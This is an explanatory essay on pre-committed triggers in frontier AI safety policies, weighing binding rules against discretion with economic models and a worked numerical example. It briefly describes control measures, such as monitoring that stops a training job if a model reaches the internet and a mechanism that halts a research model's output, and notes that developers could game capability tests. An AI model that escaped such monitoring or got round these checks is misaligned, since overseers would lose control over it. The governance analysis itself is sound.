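# Pre-committed triggers for deploying and scaling frontier AI, and the flexibility they cost

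## What a pre-committed trigger is

A pre-committed trigger is a rule, written before an event, that settles what an organisation will do if the event happens. In artificial intelligence, such a rule ties a condition to a response. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A company that builds them might promise, for instance, that if a new model shows a certain dangerous ability, it will hold the model back until protections are ready. Without a trigger, whoever is in charge when the event happens decides what to do, knowing more than anyone knew earlier and often under more pressure. This freedom to decide at the time is usually called discretion, and an organisation gives up some of it by adopting a trigger.

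Most published triggers appear in safety frameworks, documents in which a company ties capability thresholds (levels of what a model can do) to safeguards such as monitoring, misuse filters and security for the model's files. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a document.

### Where the idea came from

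OpenAI's 2018 charter contained an early trigger. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The principles that OpenAI issued in April 2026 no longer contain the promise, as Euronews (2026) reported. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on these documents. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks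 would be intolerable unless mitigated. They also agreed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if nothing could keep its risks below those thresholds. These promises were voluntary, according to the text archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea in 2023, then described it in general form in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment and called it "if-then commitments".

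Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development as needed to get them there in time. Part of the appeal is that people who expect the dangerous capability next year and people who expect it never can agree to the same commitment, because the second group expects it to require little beyond some testing. The commitment also gives test designers something definite to look for and helps a company work out which security staff to hire before it needs them. Karnofsky acknowledges that the form suits risks that come as a few discrete catastrophes, but is a poor fit for harms that build up over many small incidents. He also grants that nobody can fully rule out that a given model has the capability, and he does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from chasing large commercial opportunities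 over the long run. One might add that agreement becomes harder to sustain as the capability gets closer, because sceptics who signed up when it looked remote then face a much more demanding promise.

"Trigger" covers more ground than "if-then commitment". The condition can be a date or a rival's move, and the response can be a go-ahead.

### The five parts

A company might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice to a weapon of mass destruction until named safeguards work. It would still have to write down the condition, how to measure it, the response, who declares the condition met, and how the promise can be amended.

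The condition is whatever has to be true for the response to follow. A condition like "can guide a novice" is too vague to apply without more detail. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, the model must be able to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky's notes add detail: the person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. In the passage METR quotes from OpenAI's framework, the condition is that the model gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 gave them.

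These two wordings can give different verdicts on the same model. Suppose novices succeed 9 percent of the time with the older tools and 12 percent with the model. The model is over Karnofsky's line, but three extra points may not count as meaningful help. If the figures were 0 and 6 percent, the model could well fall below the line and still count as meaningful help.

The measurement is the test that decides whether the condition holds. Ideally, researchers would give novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model, but nobody can run that study because it would produce weapons. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which was the common method when Karnofsky wrote. Those questions are easier than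 the real task, so a model that fails them probably cannot advise a weapon-maker, but one that passes may or may not be able to. Companies therefore leave a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the capability is near.

So in practice, an event milder than the written condition often sets off the response. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices. The companies had not shown that the models could give such help.

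The response in the example lasts "until named safeguards work", so it needs a second test, for whether they work. Karnofsky's test is that a determined user must reliably fail to get the advice out of the model, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone run the model without the company's protections. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even store it. A red team, a group whose job is to break the safeguards, can check the first condition by trying to extract the advice. Real frameworks have left the safeguard condition open. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, for example, named its capability levels but left the matching safeguards to case-by-case judgement, so the company kept much of its discretion.

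Somebody then has to declare the condition met, and because the tests require so much judgement, who does so can matter as much as the wording. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions two bodies that may review the company's determinations, an internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both belong to the organisation that gains from a release. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments will succeed in the long run only if qualified outside auditors appear and regulation backs them.

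The rule for amendment specifies who may change the other four parts, how, and with what notice. The Seoul text lets companies change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly. METR found that all twelve frameworks provide for their own updating, but only nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Companies also use the power to amend when a model is nearing a threshold. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in those circumstances in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

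### Where in a model's life a trigger can sit

Bengio and colleagues describe the stages in which developers make a frontier model. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pretrain the model on vast amounts of text, images or audio, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training refines with chosen examples and rewards for good outputs. Developers then add software around the model, such as a chat window and filters, and deploy it, often inside the company before releasing it to the public. They continue to update the model after release.

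A trigger can sit at any of these points. A trigger before pretraining saves the most money, but there is no model to test yet, so the condition has to rest on a forecast, an earlier model or the size of the planned run. A developer can also use its discretion to be cautious and delay at this point without a trigger. For example, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* in The Straits Times.

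OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during training once a model reaches the level it calls Critical, regardless of release plans. Astra became the first OpenAI model at that level in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before outside users get access.

The example promise covers only release. The company could keep the dangerous model on its own servers, let employees work with it and guard its weights poorly against theft without breaking the promise. Karnofsky's demand about storage closes part of that gap. Another gap opens after release, because post-training and extra computing at the time of use now account for more of the gains in capability than they used to. A model that passed its test may therefore need another within months.

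### Holding back and letting go

The example is a hold trigger because its response stops, delays or restricts something. A release trigger instead lets a release, a use or an expansion go ahead without a new decision once its condition holds.

The end of a hold permits a release but doesn't require one. When the safeguards in the example pass their test, the company may release the model, wait, or test again. A release trigger takes away that later choice too. Frameworks mostly avoid release triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, had separate headings for continuing deployment and scaling and for restricting them, but a "Safeguards Decision" came first, so people still had to decide. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period before a new model may help to improve future ones is closer to a release trigger, because the wait ends after a fixed time. A badly set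 hold trigger delays a harmless model, whereas a badly set release trigger allows the release of a dangerous one because nobody had to review it again.

Conditions vary as much as responses do. A condition based on a model's capabilities is close to the harm that people fear, but capabilities are hard to measure. Computing power is easy to count and known in advance. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. But the same shift towards post-training and computing at the time of use weakens the link between the size of a training run and what the model can do. The condition can also be a date, which requires no judgement but takes no account of the model.

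Incidents are a firmer basis for a trigger, but they mean something has already gone wrong. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access, and the training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. Conditions on rivals' conduct, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, require knowing what other companies are doing, which those companies have reason to hide. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists its commitments about competitors in a separate appendix.

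### How tightly a trigger binds

The "loss of flexibility" from a trigger can range from being a little embarrassed to override it to being unable to override it at all, though people speak of it as one thing.

A statement of intent limits a developer's flexibility least. Under OpenAI's charter, a typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with the specifics left to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI could always have argued that no rival qualified, so it gave up almost no freedom of action and risked only its reputation for sincerity.

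A published policy with a definite response is harder to abandon. The company can still amend it, but not quietly, because outsiders can compare the old and new versions and ask why the change came when it did.

When the law requires a company to keep its commitments, someone outside the company has standing to object if it doesn't. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. A developer that departs from its framework therefore breaks the law as well as its promise. But the developer still writes the framework, and can keep its flexibility by wording it loosely.

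With an automatic response, nobody deliberates between the condition and its effect. When OpenAI's system stops a training job, no manager first considers whether the alarm was false. The company does lose that discretion, but only briefly, since staff can look into the alarm and restart the job, and the company can remove the switch it installed. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also has a mechanism that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Although fast, this mechanism is discretionary, because a person must still give the instruction.

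Some triggered steps cannot be reversed at all. If a release trigger leads a company to publish a model's weights, anyone with a copy can strip out the protections, and the company cannot recall the copies. Deleting a model is nearly as hard to reverse. A company that destroyed a model it could not store safely could train another, but Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. If better information arrived a week later, the company could not use it to undo a release, and using it to undo a deletion would be very expensive.

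| Condition rests on | Real example | Response | Type | How it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | OpenAI's framework, 2025: the model gives novices meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat (METR) | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Hold | Published policy, with California law behind it |
| Computing power | EU AI Act, Article 51: training takes more than 10²⁵ operations | The developer notifies the European Commission and takes on further duties | Neither: it adds duties | Law |
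| Date or elapsed time | Anthropic, 2026: 14 days pass (The Straits Times) | The new model may help to improve future models | Release | Company's own rule |
| Incident | OpenAI, 2026: monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet (日本時事新聞) | The training job stops | Hold | Automatic mechanism |
| Rivals' conduct | OpenAI's charter, 2018: a safety-conscious project comes close to artificial general intelligence first (OpenAI) | OpenAI stops competing and starts assisting | Hold | Statement of intent, dropped in 2026 |

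## Deciding whether to bind a later decision

A decision-maker who isn't bound by a rule can still do what the rule would have required, or do something else if the facts call for it, so discretion seems never to be worse than a rule. In *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, Stanley Fischer describes this as the weak point in the case for monetary rules until 1977, because a central bank could always adopt a desirable policy at its own discretion. Anyone who defends a trigger has to explain how fewer options later could leave people better off.

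### Why anyone would give up a choice

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, gave one reason to bind a later decision in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which is that other people act on what they expect you to do. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to one buyer and $15,000 to anyone else, and the seller knows it. Any price in between would suit both sides, so either can hold out for a better one. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away. If the seller knows about the bet, he does best to accept $16,000, so the buyer gains by having made it worse for himself to pay more.

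The bet works only if the seller hears of it in time, believes it, and has not already made a similar bet of his own. Breaking it must also cost the buyer more than he would gain. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to a possible promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They describe two weaknesses that a company's promise shares. As the technology advances, the gain from breaking the promise may grow until a penalty that once looked large is trivial. The people in charge may also change, or change their minds, so the sincerity of today's leaders is weak evidence that the promise will be kept.

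Someone whose preferences will change can have a reason to bind her later decisions even when nobody else is watching. The economist Robert Strotz showed this in a 1956 paper on people who give extra weight to the immediate present. Suppose a person counts anything that is not immediate at half its value. Asked today to choose between $10 in 30 days and $15 in 31 days, she halves both and prefers the $15. On day 30, the $10 is immediate and the $15 still counts as $7.50, so she takes the $10. She has learned nothing in the meantime and could have predicted the reversal. This is called time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best today will no longer look best to her when she must carry it out. In Strotz's setting, only a person who discounts the future at a constant rate avoids it. Anyone else who foresees the reversal can restrict her later options or settle for the best plan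 that she will actually follow later. John's *When Commitment Fails* gives everyday examples of such restrictions, like taking only a fixed amount of cash to the shops.

*Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster, is about a stronger restriction. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster held that a resolution alone does not bind a person. He has to set up something outside his own head, such as ropes and a crew with blocked ears, that a later change of mind can't easily undo. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became more doubtful about treating constitutions this way, because the people who write them mostly bind others. The same doubt applies to AI companies, since the people who write a trigger may have left by the time it fires, and their successors may know more and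 have judgment at least as good.

Kydland and Prescott (1977) made the argument that Fischer dates to that year, and it does not depend on weak will or changing preferences. *Rules Rather than Discretion* assumes that everyone agrees on one fixed measure of social welfare and that policymakers know the timing and size of the effects of their actions. Discretion still goes wrong, because people base what they do now partly on what they expect policymakers to do later.

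One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people believed the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be the government's best choice, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams and levees. Each of the government's decisions is right at the time, yet together they lead to the outcome it wanted to avoid.

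The mathematics takes only two periods. The policymaker sets policy π₁ and then π₂, and the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂. The public's first decision already depends on the later policy, so x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂), while x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). Welfare is S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂). A policymaker who chooses π₂ when period 2 arrives treats x₁ as settled and looks for the point where

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

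A policymaker who could fix π₂ at the start would also count its effect on x₁:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The added term is the only reason to prefer a rule. If expectations about later policy don't affect earlier behaviour, or if changes in that behaviour don't affect welfare, the term is zero and discretion does just as well.

The best-known application is inflation. Kydland and Prescott assume that unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A central bank with discretion therefore has a reason to create more inflation than people expect. People anticipate this and expect higher inflation, so the economy ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues use a more modern model to compare a central bank that can't commit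 with one that follows an inflation target, and find that this kind of loss is large. The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's Nobel Prize (2004) extends the point to many policy decisions, including tax rates.

This argument applies only partly to AI. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon does not depend on what anyone expects the company to do. Kydland and Prescott would call that part of the problem a game against nature, and their argument gives no reason to bind there. But expectations do affect the staff who build the safeguards. If they believe that management will release a finished model even when its safeguards are late, they have less reason to finish on time. Management then faces a finished model, impatient customers and missing safeguards, much as the government faced houses on the flood plain. A hold trigger can change what staff do months before it fires,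 but only if they expect management to enforce it.

Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from one. They also wanted rules to be slow and difficult to change except in emergencies, and suggested that Congress might legislate rules that took effect only after two years.

### What waiting is worth

A separate line of work in economics looks at the value of learning more before making a decision. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the development can't be undone and people will later know more about what the area is worth. They found that someone who only compares expected benefits will develop too readily, because the comparison leaves out the chance to act on the later information. Even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk should therefore demand more from an irreversible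 project than from a reversible one. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year, showing that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average choose irreversible options too readily.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck worked out the idea for business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their opening example, a firm can build a factory for $1,600 that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year, the price will move to $300 or $100 with equal probability and then stay there. At 10 percent interest, building today is worth $2,200 − $1,600 = $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 0.5 × ($3,000 − $1,600/1.1), or about $773. The extra $173 is option value, the gain from keeping the choice open until the firm knows more.

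These results assume that the information will arrive whether or not anyone goes ahead. If a company can learn about a model's effects only by releasing it, the case for waiting is weaker. The results also assume that whoever waits will use the information well. Suppose the firm's managers are so attached to the factory that they will build it next year whatever the price. Waiting then carries an expected loss of about $227, from 0.5 × ($1,000 − $1,600/1.1), which lowers its value from $773 to $545. The firm would do better to build at once.

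Irreversibility is a reason to hold an AI model, but also a reason not to promise to hold it whatever happens. A company can release a held model next month but can't recall published weights, so holding preserves a choice. A rule that keeps the hold in place after the evidence has changed removes that choice and prevents the company from acting on what it learned while it waited. Option value therefore supports a hold that new evidence can end, as long as the people reading the evidence will read it honestly, which Strotz gives a reason to doubt.

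### Weighing commitment against flexibility

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) analyzes how many of her later choices a person should remove when she expects both temptation and new information. She has a fixed sum to divide between spending now, c, and spending later, k. Beforehand, she values a division at θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure her satisfaction from each kind of spending and θ is a shock she can't predict, such as a sudden need for money. When she chooses, she values it at θU(c) + βW(k), where β is between 0 and 1 and a lower β means stronger temptation. She should keep every option if there is no temptation, and commit to a single division in advance if there are no shocks.

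A person deciding whether to bind her later spending must trade commitment against flexibility because only she can observe θ, the shock that determines how much she should spend. If an outsider could verify the shock, she could sign a contract setting the right amount of spending for each case and lose nothing. For an AI company, this suggests that facts an outside auditor can check belong in the trigger's condition. The hard trade-off remains for facts that managers know but can't prove.

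With only two possible shocks, the best arrangement imposes the same division in both cases when β is at or below the ratio of the low shock to the high one. For example, if an urgent need makes present spending 1.5 times as valuable as an ordinary one does, she should allow herself no flexibility once β falls to two-thirds. With a continuous range of shocks, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving for the most urgent cases. Amador and colleagues explain that at the top of the range, the tempted person wants to spend more than any genuine need would justify, so letting her spend according to the need she claims doesn't help.

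A simple minimum, with complete freedom to save more, is the best arrangement only if F(θ) + θ(1 − β)f(θ) keeps rising up to the point where the minimum starts to bind. Here F(θ) is the share of shocks no larger than θ, and f(θ) is their density at θ. Many common distributions meet this condition, and nearly all do when temptation is weak. When the condition fails, the saver can do better by also removing some options in the middle of the range. The best minimum is higher when temptation is stronger.

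Amador and colleagues also apply the result to a government that knows more than its citizens about the value of public services but likes spending too much. The citizens should cap its spending and leave it free below the cap. An AI company that knows its model better than outsiders do, and is too keen to release it, is in a similar position. By analogy, its trigger should set a floor for safeguards and leave management free to do more, with a higher floor where commercial pressure is stronger. The analogy is imperfect because people can adjust savings dollar by dollar, whereas a release is closer to a yes-or-no choice. Amador and colleagues also assume that the floor will hold.

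Susanne Lohmann's 1992 article *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* models a commitment with an escape clause. A policymaker appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the policymaker does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker does too little to steady the economy when output suffers a shock. The policymaker therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but incurs a penalty for using it. In ordinary times, dismissal isn't worth the penalty, so the banker has a free hand. After an extreme shock it would be, so the banker gives way before the policymaker has to act. The best penalty in the model is above zero, since a zero penalty would bring back full discretion, but low enough that the policymaker would sometimes accept it. An escape clause in an AI policy would need a comparable penalty to work in the same way.

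An escape clause also brings back the flood-plain problem. If staff expect the company to invoke the clause whenever safeguards are late, they may let the safeguards run late and so create the emergency that justifies invoking it. Using the clause therefore has to carry a penalty, even when the exception looks reasonable by the time someone asks for it.

Lohmann's policymaker knows what kinds of shock to expect, but *Monetary Policy Strategies* (Flood and Isard 1988) considers policymakers who don't know how the economy works or how likely the various shocks are. It favours mixing a simple, verifiable rule with discretion when people have little experience of the shocks, waiting to learn about them is harmful, and time inconsistency is a serious problem. *Simple Rules, Discretion and Monetary Policy* (Flood and Isard 1989) shows that such a mixture can beat both complete discretion and rigid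 adherence to the rule. Frontier AI fits these conditions fairly well, since nobody has data on how often dangerous models appear. But the condition about delay assumes that reacting slowly does the damage, and a few weeks of further study may do little harm if a test has fired while the model is still on the company's own servers.

### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. A test for a dangerous capability has flagged a new model. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, holding any model causes a loss of 10, and releasing a safe one causes no loss. The company could bind itself to hold every model the test flags, or it could leave the decision to managers, who will have the results of a later review. That review clears 75 percent of safe models and mistakenly clears 2 percent of dangerous ones.

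Suppose first that 70 percent of the models that fire the test are dangerous. Always holding costs 10. Sound discretion means releasing the models that the review clears and holding the rest, and its expected cost has two parts:

- Dangerous models: 0.7 × (0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 10) = 0.7 × 11.8 = 8.26.
- Safe models: 0.3 × (0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 10) = 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75.

The expected loss under discretion totals 9.01, which is 0.99 less than under the rule. But managers may also yield to pressure and release the model whatever the review finds, which brings an expected loss of 0.7 × 100 = 70. If the chance of that is y, the expected loss under discretion is 9.01(1 − y) + 70y. This exceeds the rule's 10 once y is greater than 0.99/60.99, or about 1.6 percent, so a board should bind its managers even if it is 98 percent sure they would resist the pressure.

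Now suppose that only 10 percent of the models that fire the test are dangerous. The expected loss is 0.1 × 11.8 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.43 under sound discretion and 0.1 × 100 = 10 if managers yield. Always holding also has an expected loss of 10. Leaving the decision to managers therefore has a lower expected loss than binding them, unless they are certain to yield, in which case the two are equal.

| Share of flagged models that are dangerous | Always hold | Follow the review | Yield to pressure | Binding wins once the chance of yielding exceeds |
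|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3.43 | 10 | Never |
| 30% | 10 | 5.29 | 30 | 19% |
| 50% | 10 | 7.15 | 50 | 6.7% |
| 70% | 10 | 9.01 | 70 | 1.6% |
| 90% | 10 | 10.87 | 90 | 0% |

In the 90 percent row, so many flagged models are dangerous that even a cleared one is too risky to release. Sound managers would ignore the clearance and hold the model back, for a loss of 10. Binding them adds nothing to that loss, and it helps if there is any chance that they will yield.

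The share of flagged models that are dangerous depends on both the test's accuracy and how common dangerous models are. If a test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, and one model in five is dangerous, about 69 percent of flagged models are dangerous. Binding is then better even when the chance of yielding is very small. If only one model in a hundred is dangerous, that share falls to about 8 percent, and binding is never better. A company therefore can't judge how reliable its trigger is without estimating how common the danger is, and for new capabilities that estimate may be little better than a guess.

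How bad the harm is, and whether anyone can reverse it, matters nearly as much. Suppose the company could withdraw a dangerous model quickly, so that releasing one caused a loss of 30 instead of 100. If 70 percent of flagged models were dangerous, the expected loss would be 8.03 under sound discretion and 21 under yielding. The chance of yielding would then have to exceed 15 percent for binding to be the better choice.

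The case for binding is also stronger when managers learn little from the review. At the 70 percent level, following the review saves 0.3 × 0.75 × 10 = 2.25 on safe models and loses 0.7 × 0.02 × 90 = 1.26 on dangerous ones released by mistake. If the review cleared fewer than 42 percent of safe models, following it would lose more than it saved. This condition is the easiest to overlook because a company may write its trigger years before anyone knows how good the later tests will be.

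The company also has to foresee the pressure its managers will face. It can expect investors to grow impatient or a rival to launch first, and its managers' judgement is least trustworthy in these situations. A company cannot draft a trigger for pressure that nobody foresaw, though such pressure may be a reason to leave an existing trigger in place.

The example also overstates the benefit of binding, because it assumes that a bound company never breaks its rule. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) drops that assumption for central banks. It models a bank that commits to a plan but abandons it with a constant, publicly known probability, with full commitment and full discretion as the two extremes. If a company breaks its hold rule with probability r, the rule's expected cost at the 70 percent level is 10 + 60r. If managers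 with discretion would yield 5 percent of the time, at an expected cost of 12.06, the rule is worth having only if it reduces the chance of a wrongful release to below about 3.4 percent. If the rule also fails 5 percent of the time, its expected cost is 13, and the company would do better to keep the review.

An escape clause with a penalty can do better than either an absolute rule or unrestricted discretion. Under such a clause, the company may release a flagged model only if it accepts a penalty of 3, perhaps in the form of a public explanation and a formal board vote. About 6 percent of the models that the review clears are dangerous, so releasing one has an expected loss of 5.9. The penalty raises this to 8.9, which is still less than the loss of 10 from holding the model, so sound managers would release it. The average loss under their discretion is now 9.73. If the penalty also deters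 most of the managers who would have yielded, cutting the chance of yielding from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the overall expected loss is 9.85, compared with 10 for always holding and 10.23 for discretion without a penalty. If the penalty were above about 4.1, sound managers would never accept it, and the clause would become an absolute rule in practice.

### The objection that keeping a bad rule is irrational

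Suppose the company has committed, without exception, to holding the model if the test fires. The test fires, but the review then clears the model. Releasing it now has an expected loss of 5.9 and holding it has a loss of 10, so a company that keeps its rule knowingly chooses the worse option. If rational agents don't knowingly choose the worse option, they can't sincerely commit to doing so either, and nobody who thinks the company is rational should believe its promise.

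Gregory Kavka isolated the difficulty in a 1983 article, *The Toxin Puzzle*. A billionaire shows you a toxin that will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to be paid, and any money you earn will be in your account before the time comes to drink. Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon, drinking the toxin won't affect whether you get the money, so you will have no reason to drink it. Since you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink it. Kavka concluded that people can't form intentions at will, because an intention depends on reasons for the act, not on the rewards of having the intention.

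The philosopher David Gauthier replied that Kavka should have judged the whole plan. Gauthier thought that a rational person carries out a plan if doing so leaves her better off than she would have been without it. Someone who intends to drink the toxin and then drinks it ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, so by this test drinking is rational. In a 1994 essay, *Assure and Threaten*, he used the same test to separate promises from failed threats. Carrying out a failed threat would leave a person worse off than if she had never made it, so the test doesn't require her to carry it out.

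By this test, a company should hold the cleared model if making the promise has already gained it more than the 4.1 it would now lose by holding. For example, regulators may have trusted the company more because of the promise, or staff may have finished safeguards on time. If the company would lose more by holding than it ever gained from the promise, it need not keep the promise. Gauthier's critics object that the benefits have already arrived by then, and drinking the toxin does nothing to secure them. Keeping the rule at that point looks like what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule worship, which is following a rule even when breaking it would do more good.

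The critics seem right about the isolated act, but a company is rarely in the position Kavka describes. His puzzle excludes side bets and other outside incentives, the tools Schelling and Elster recommended. If breaking the promise carries a penalty of 5, the expected loss is 10.9 from releasing the cleared model and 10 from holding it, so a rational company holds it even without Gauthier's theory. A company that will make many promises also has a reputation to protect, unlike Kavka's drinker, who faces a single choice.

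Another difference between the puzzle and an AI trigger makes the objection harder to dismiss. The drinker could have predicted everything she learns between midnight and the afternoon. The company has learned the result of the review, and 94 out of 100 models that the review clears are safe. A penalty gives the company a good reason to obey the rule, but obeying still means holding those 94 safe models to stop the six unsafe ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists "rigidity and mistaken commitments" among the dangers when AI systems can commit themselves, and suggests research on limiting the power to commit. A company that writes its own trigger can limit that power in advance by stating what evidence would end the hold and who must confirm it.

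## Choosing what to measure and where to set the line

Binding a company's managers to a trigger is worthwhile when most of the models that set it off are dangerous. Whether they are depends on what the trigger measures and where its threshold is set. Policymakers and developers have five main candidates: the computing power used in training, tests of what a model can do, estimates of risk, incidents, and pretraining loss, which scores how well a model predicts text. A good measure would give early warning, track the danger closely, resist manipulation and stay meaningful for years. It is hard to find one measure that does all four, because what a company can measure before a model exists is only loosely related to what the model will be able to do.

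| Measure | When it can warn | Link to danger | How a developer could game it | What makes it date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run | Loose | Move computing to stages the count leaves out | Cheaper training methods |
| Pretraining loss | During the run, or before it by forecast | Loose, and unknown in advance | Change the data, the text units or the training goal | Gains made after pretraining |
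| Capability tests | Once there is a model to test | Closer | Test without much effort | Models that reach the top of the scale |
| Estimated risk | Whenever someone makes an estimate | Closest in principle | Choose favourable assumptions | New threats and new safeguards |
| Incidents | After harm or a near miss | Direct | Monitor less, or define incidents narrowly | Little, if monitoring keeps up |

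### Computing power

A developer can estimate how much computing power (compute) a training run will take before it starts. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (the words and word fragments it trains on). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Outsiders can also check such figures. Some experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) counted this as an advantage, but the group was divided on what role compute thresholds should play.

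Compute is a poor guide to danger. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), some models that take a lot of compute may pose little concern, while some that take much less could pose significant risks. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a given capability requires. If the requirement fell by two-thirds every year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years from now and fall well under the line. Meanwhile, cheaper chips push more ordinary models over it. Moving the line can fix only one of these errors, and it makes the other worse.

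*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore recommends using the threshold as a filter to identify models for further scrutiny, and having a way to update it. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can amend the threshold, and a developer can argue that its model is an exception.

The United States briefly had a higher line. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same 10²⁶ figure to define a frontier model.

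Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds against two common complaints. The first is that companies could train models secretly. The article considers this very unlikely because a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the developer would probably get caught. The second is that reasoning models could fall below the threshold because they gain much of their ability after pretraining. Regulators could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning (training by reward) or for running the model.

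That would help with the count, but it wouldn't show which of the models above the line are dangerous. Probably few are, so compute is a much better trigger for a less burdensome step, such as a report to a regulator or a round of tests, than for stopping a release.

### Capability tests and estimates of risk

Most companies base their hold triggers on capabilities. Capabilities are currently easier to measure than risk, according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. But a capability threshold can miss how people will use a system after its release. The brief also describes outcome-based thresholds, which start from an intolerable outcome and set out scenarios in which someone could use a model to produce it.

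A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A threshold for AI might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

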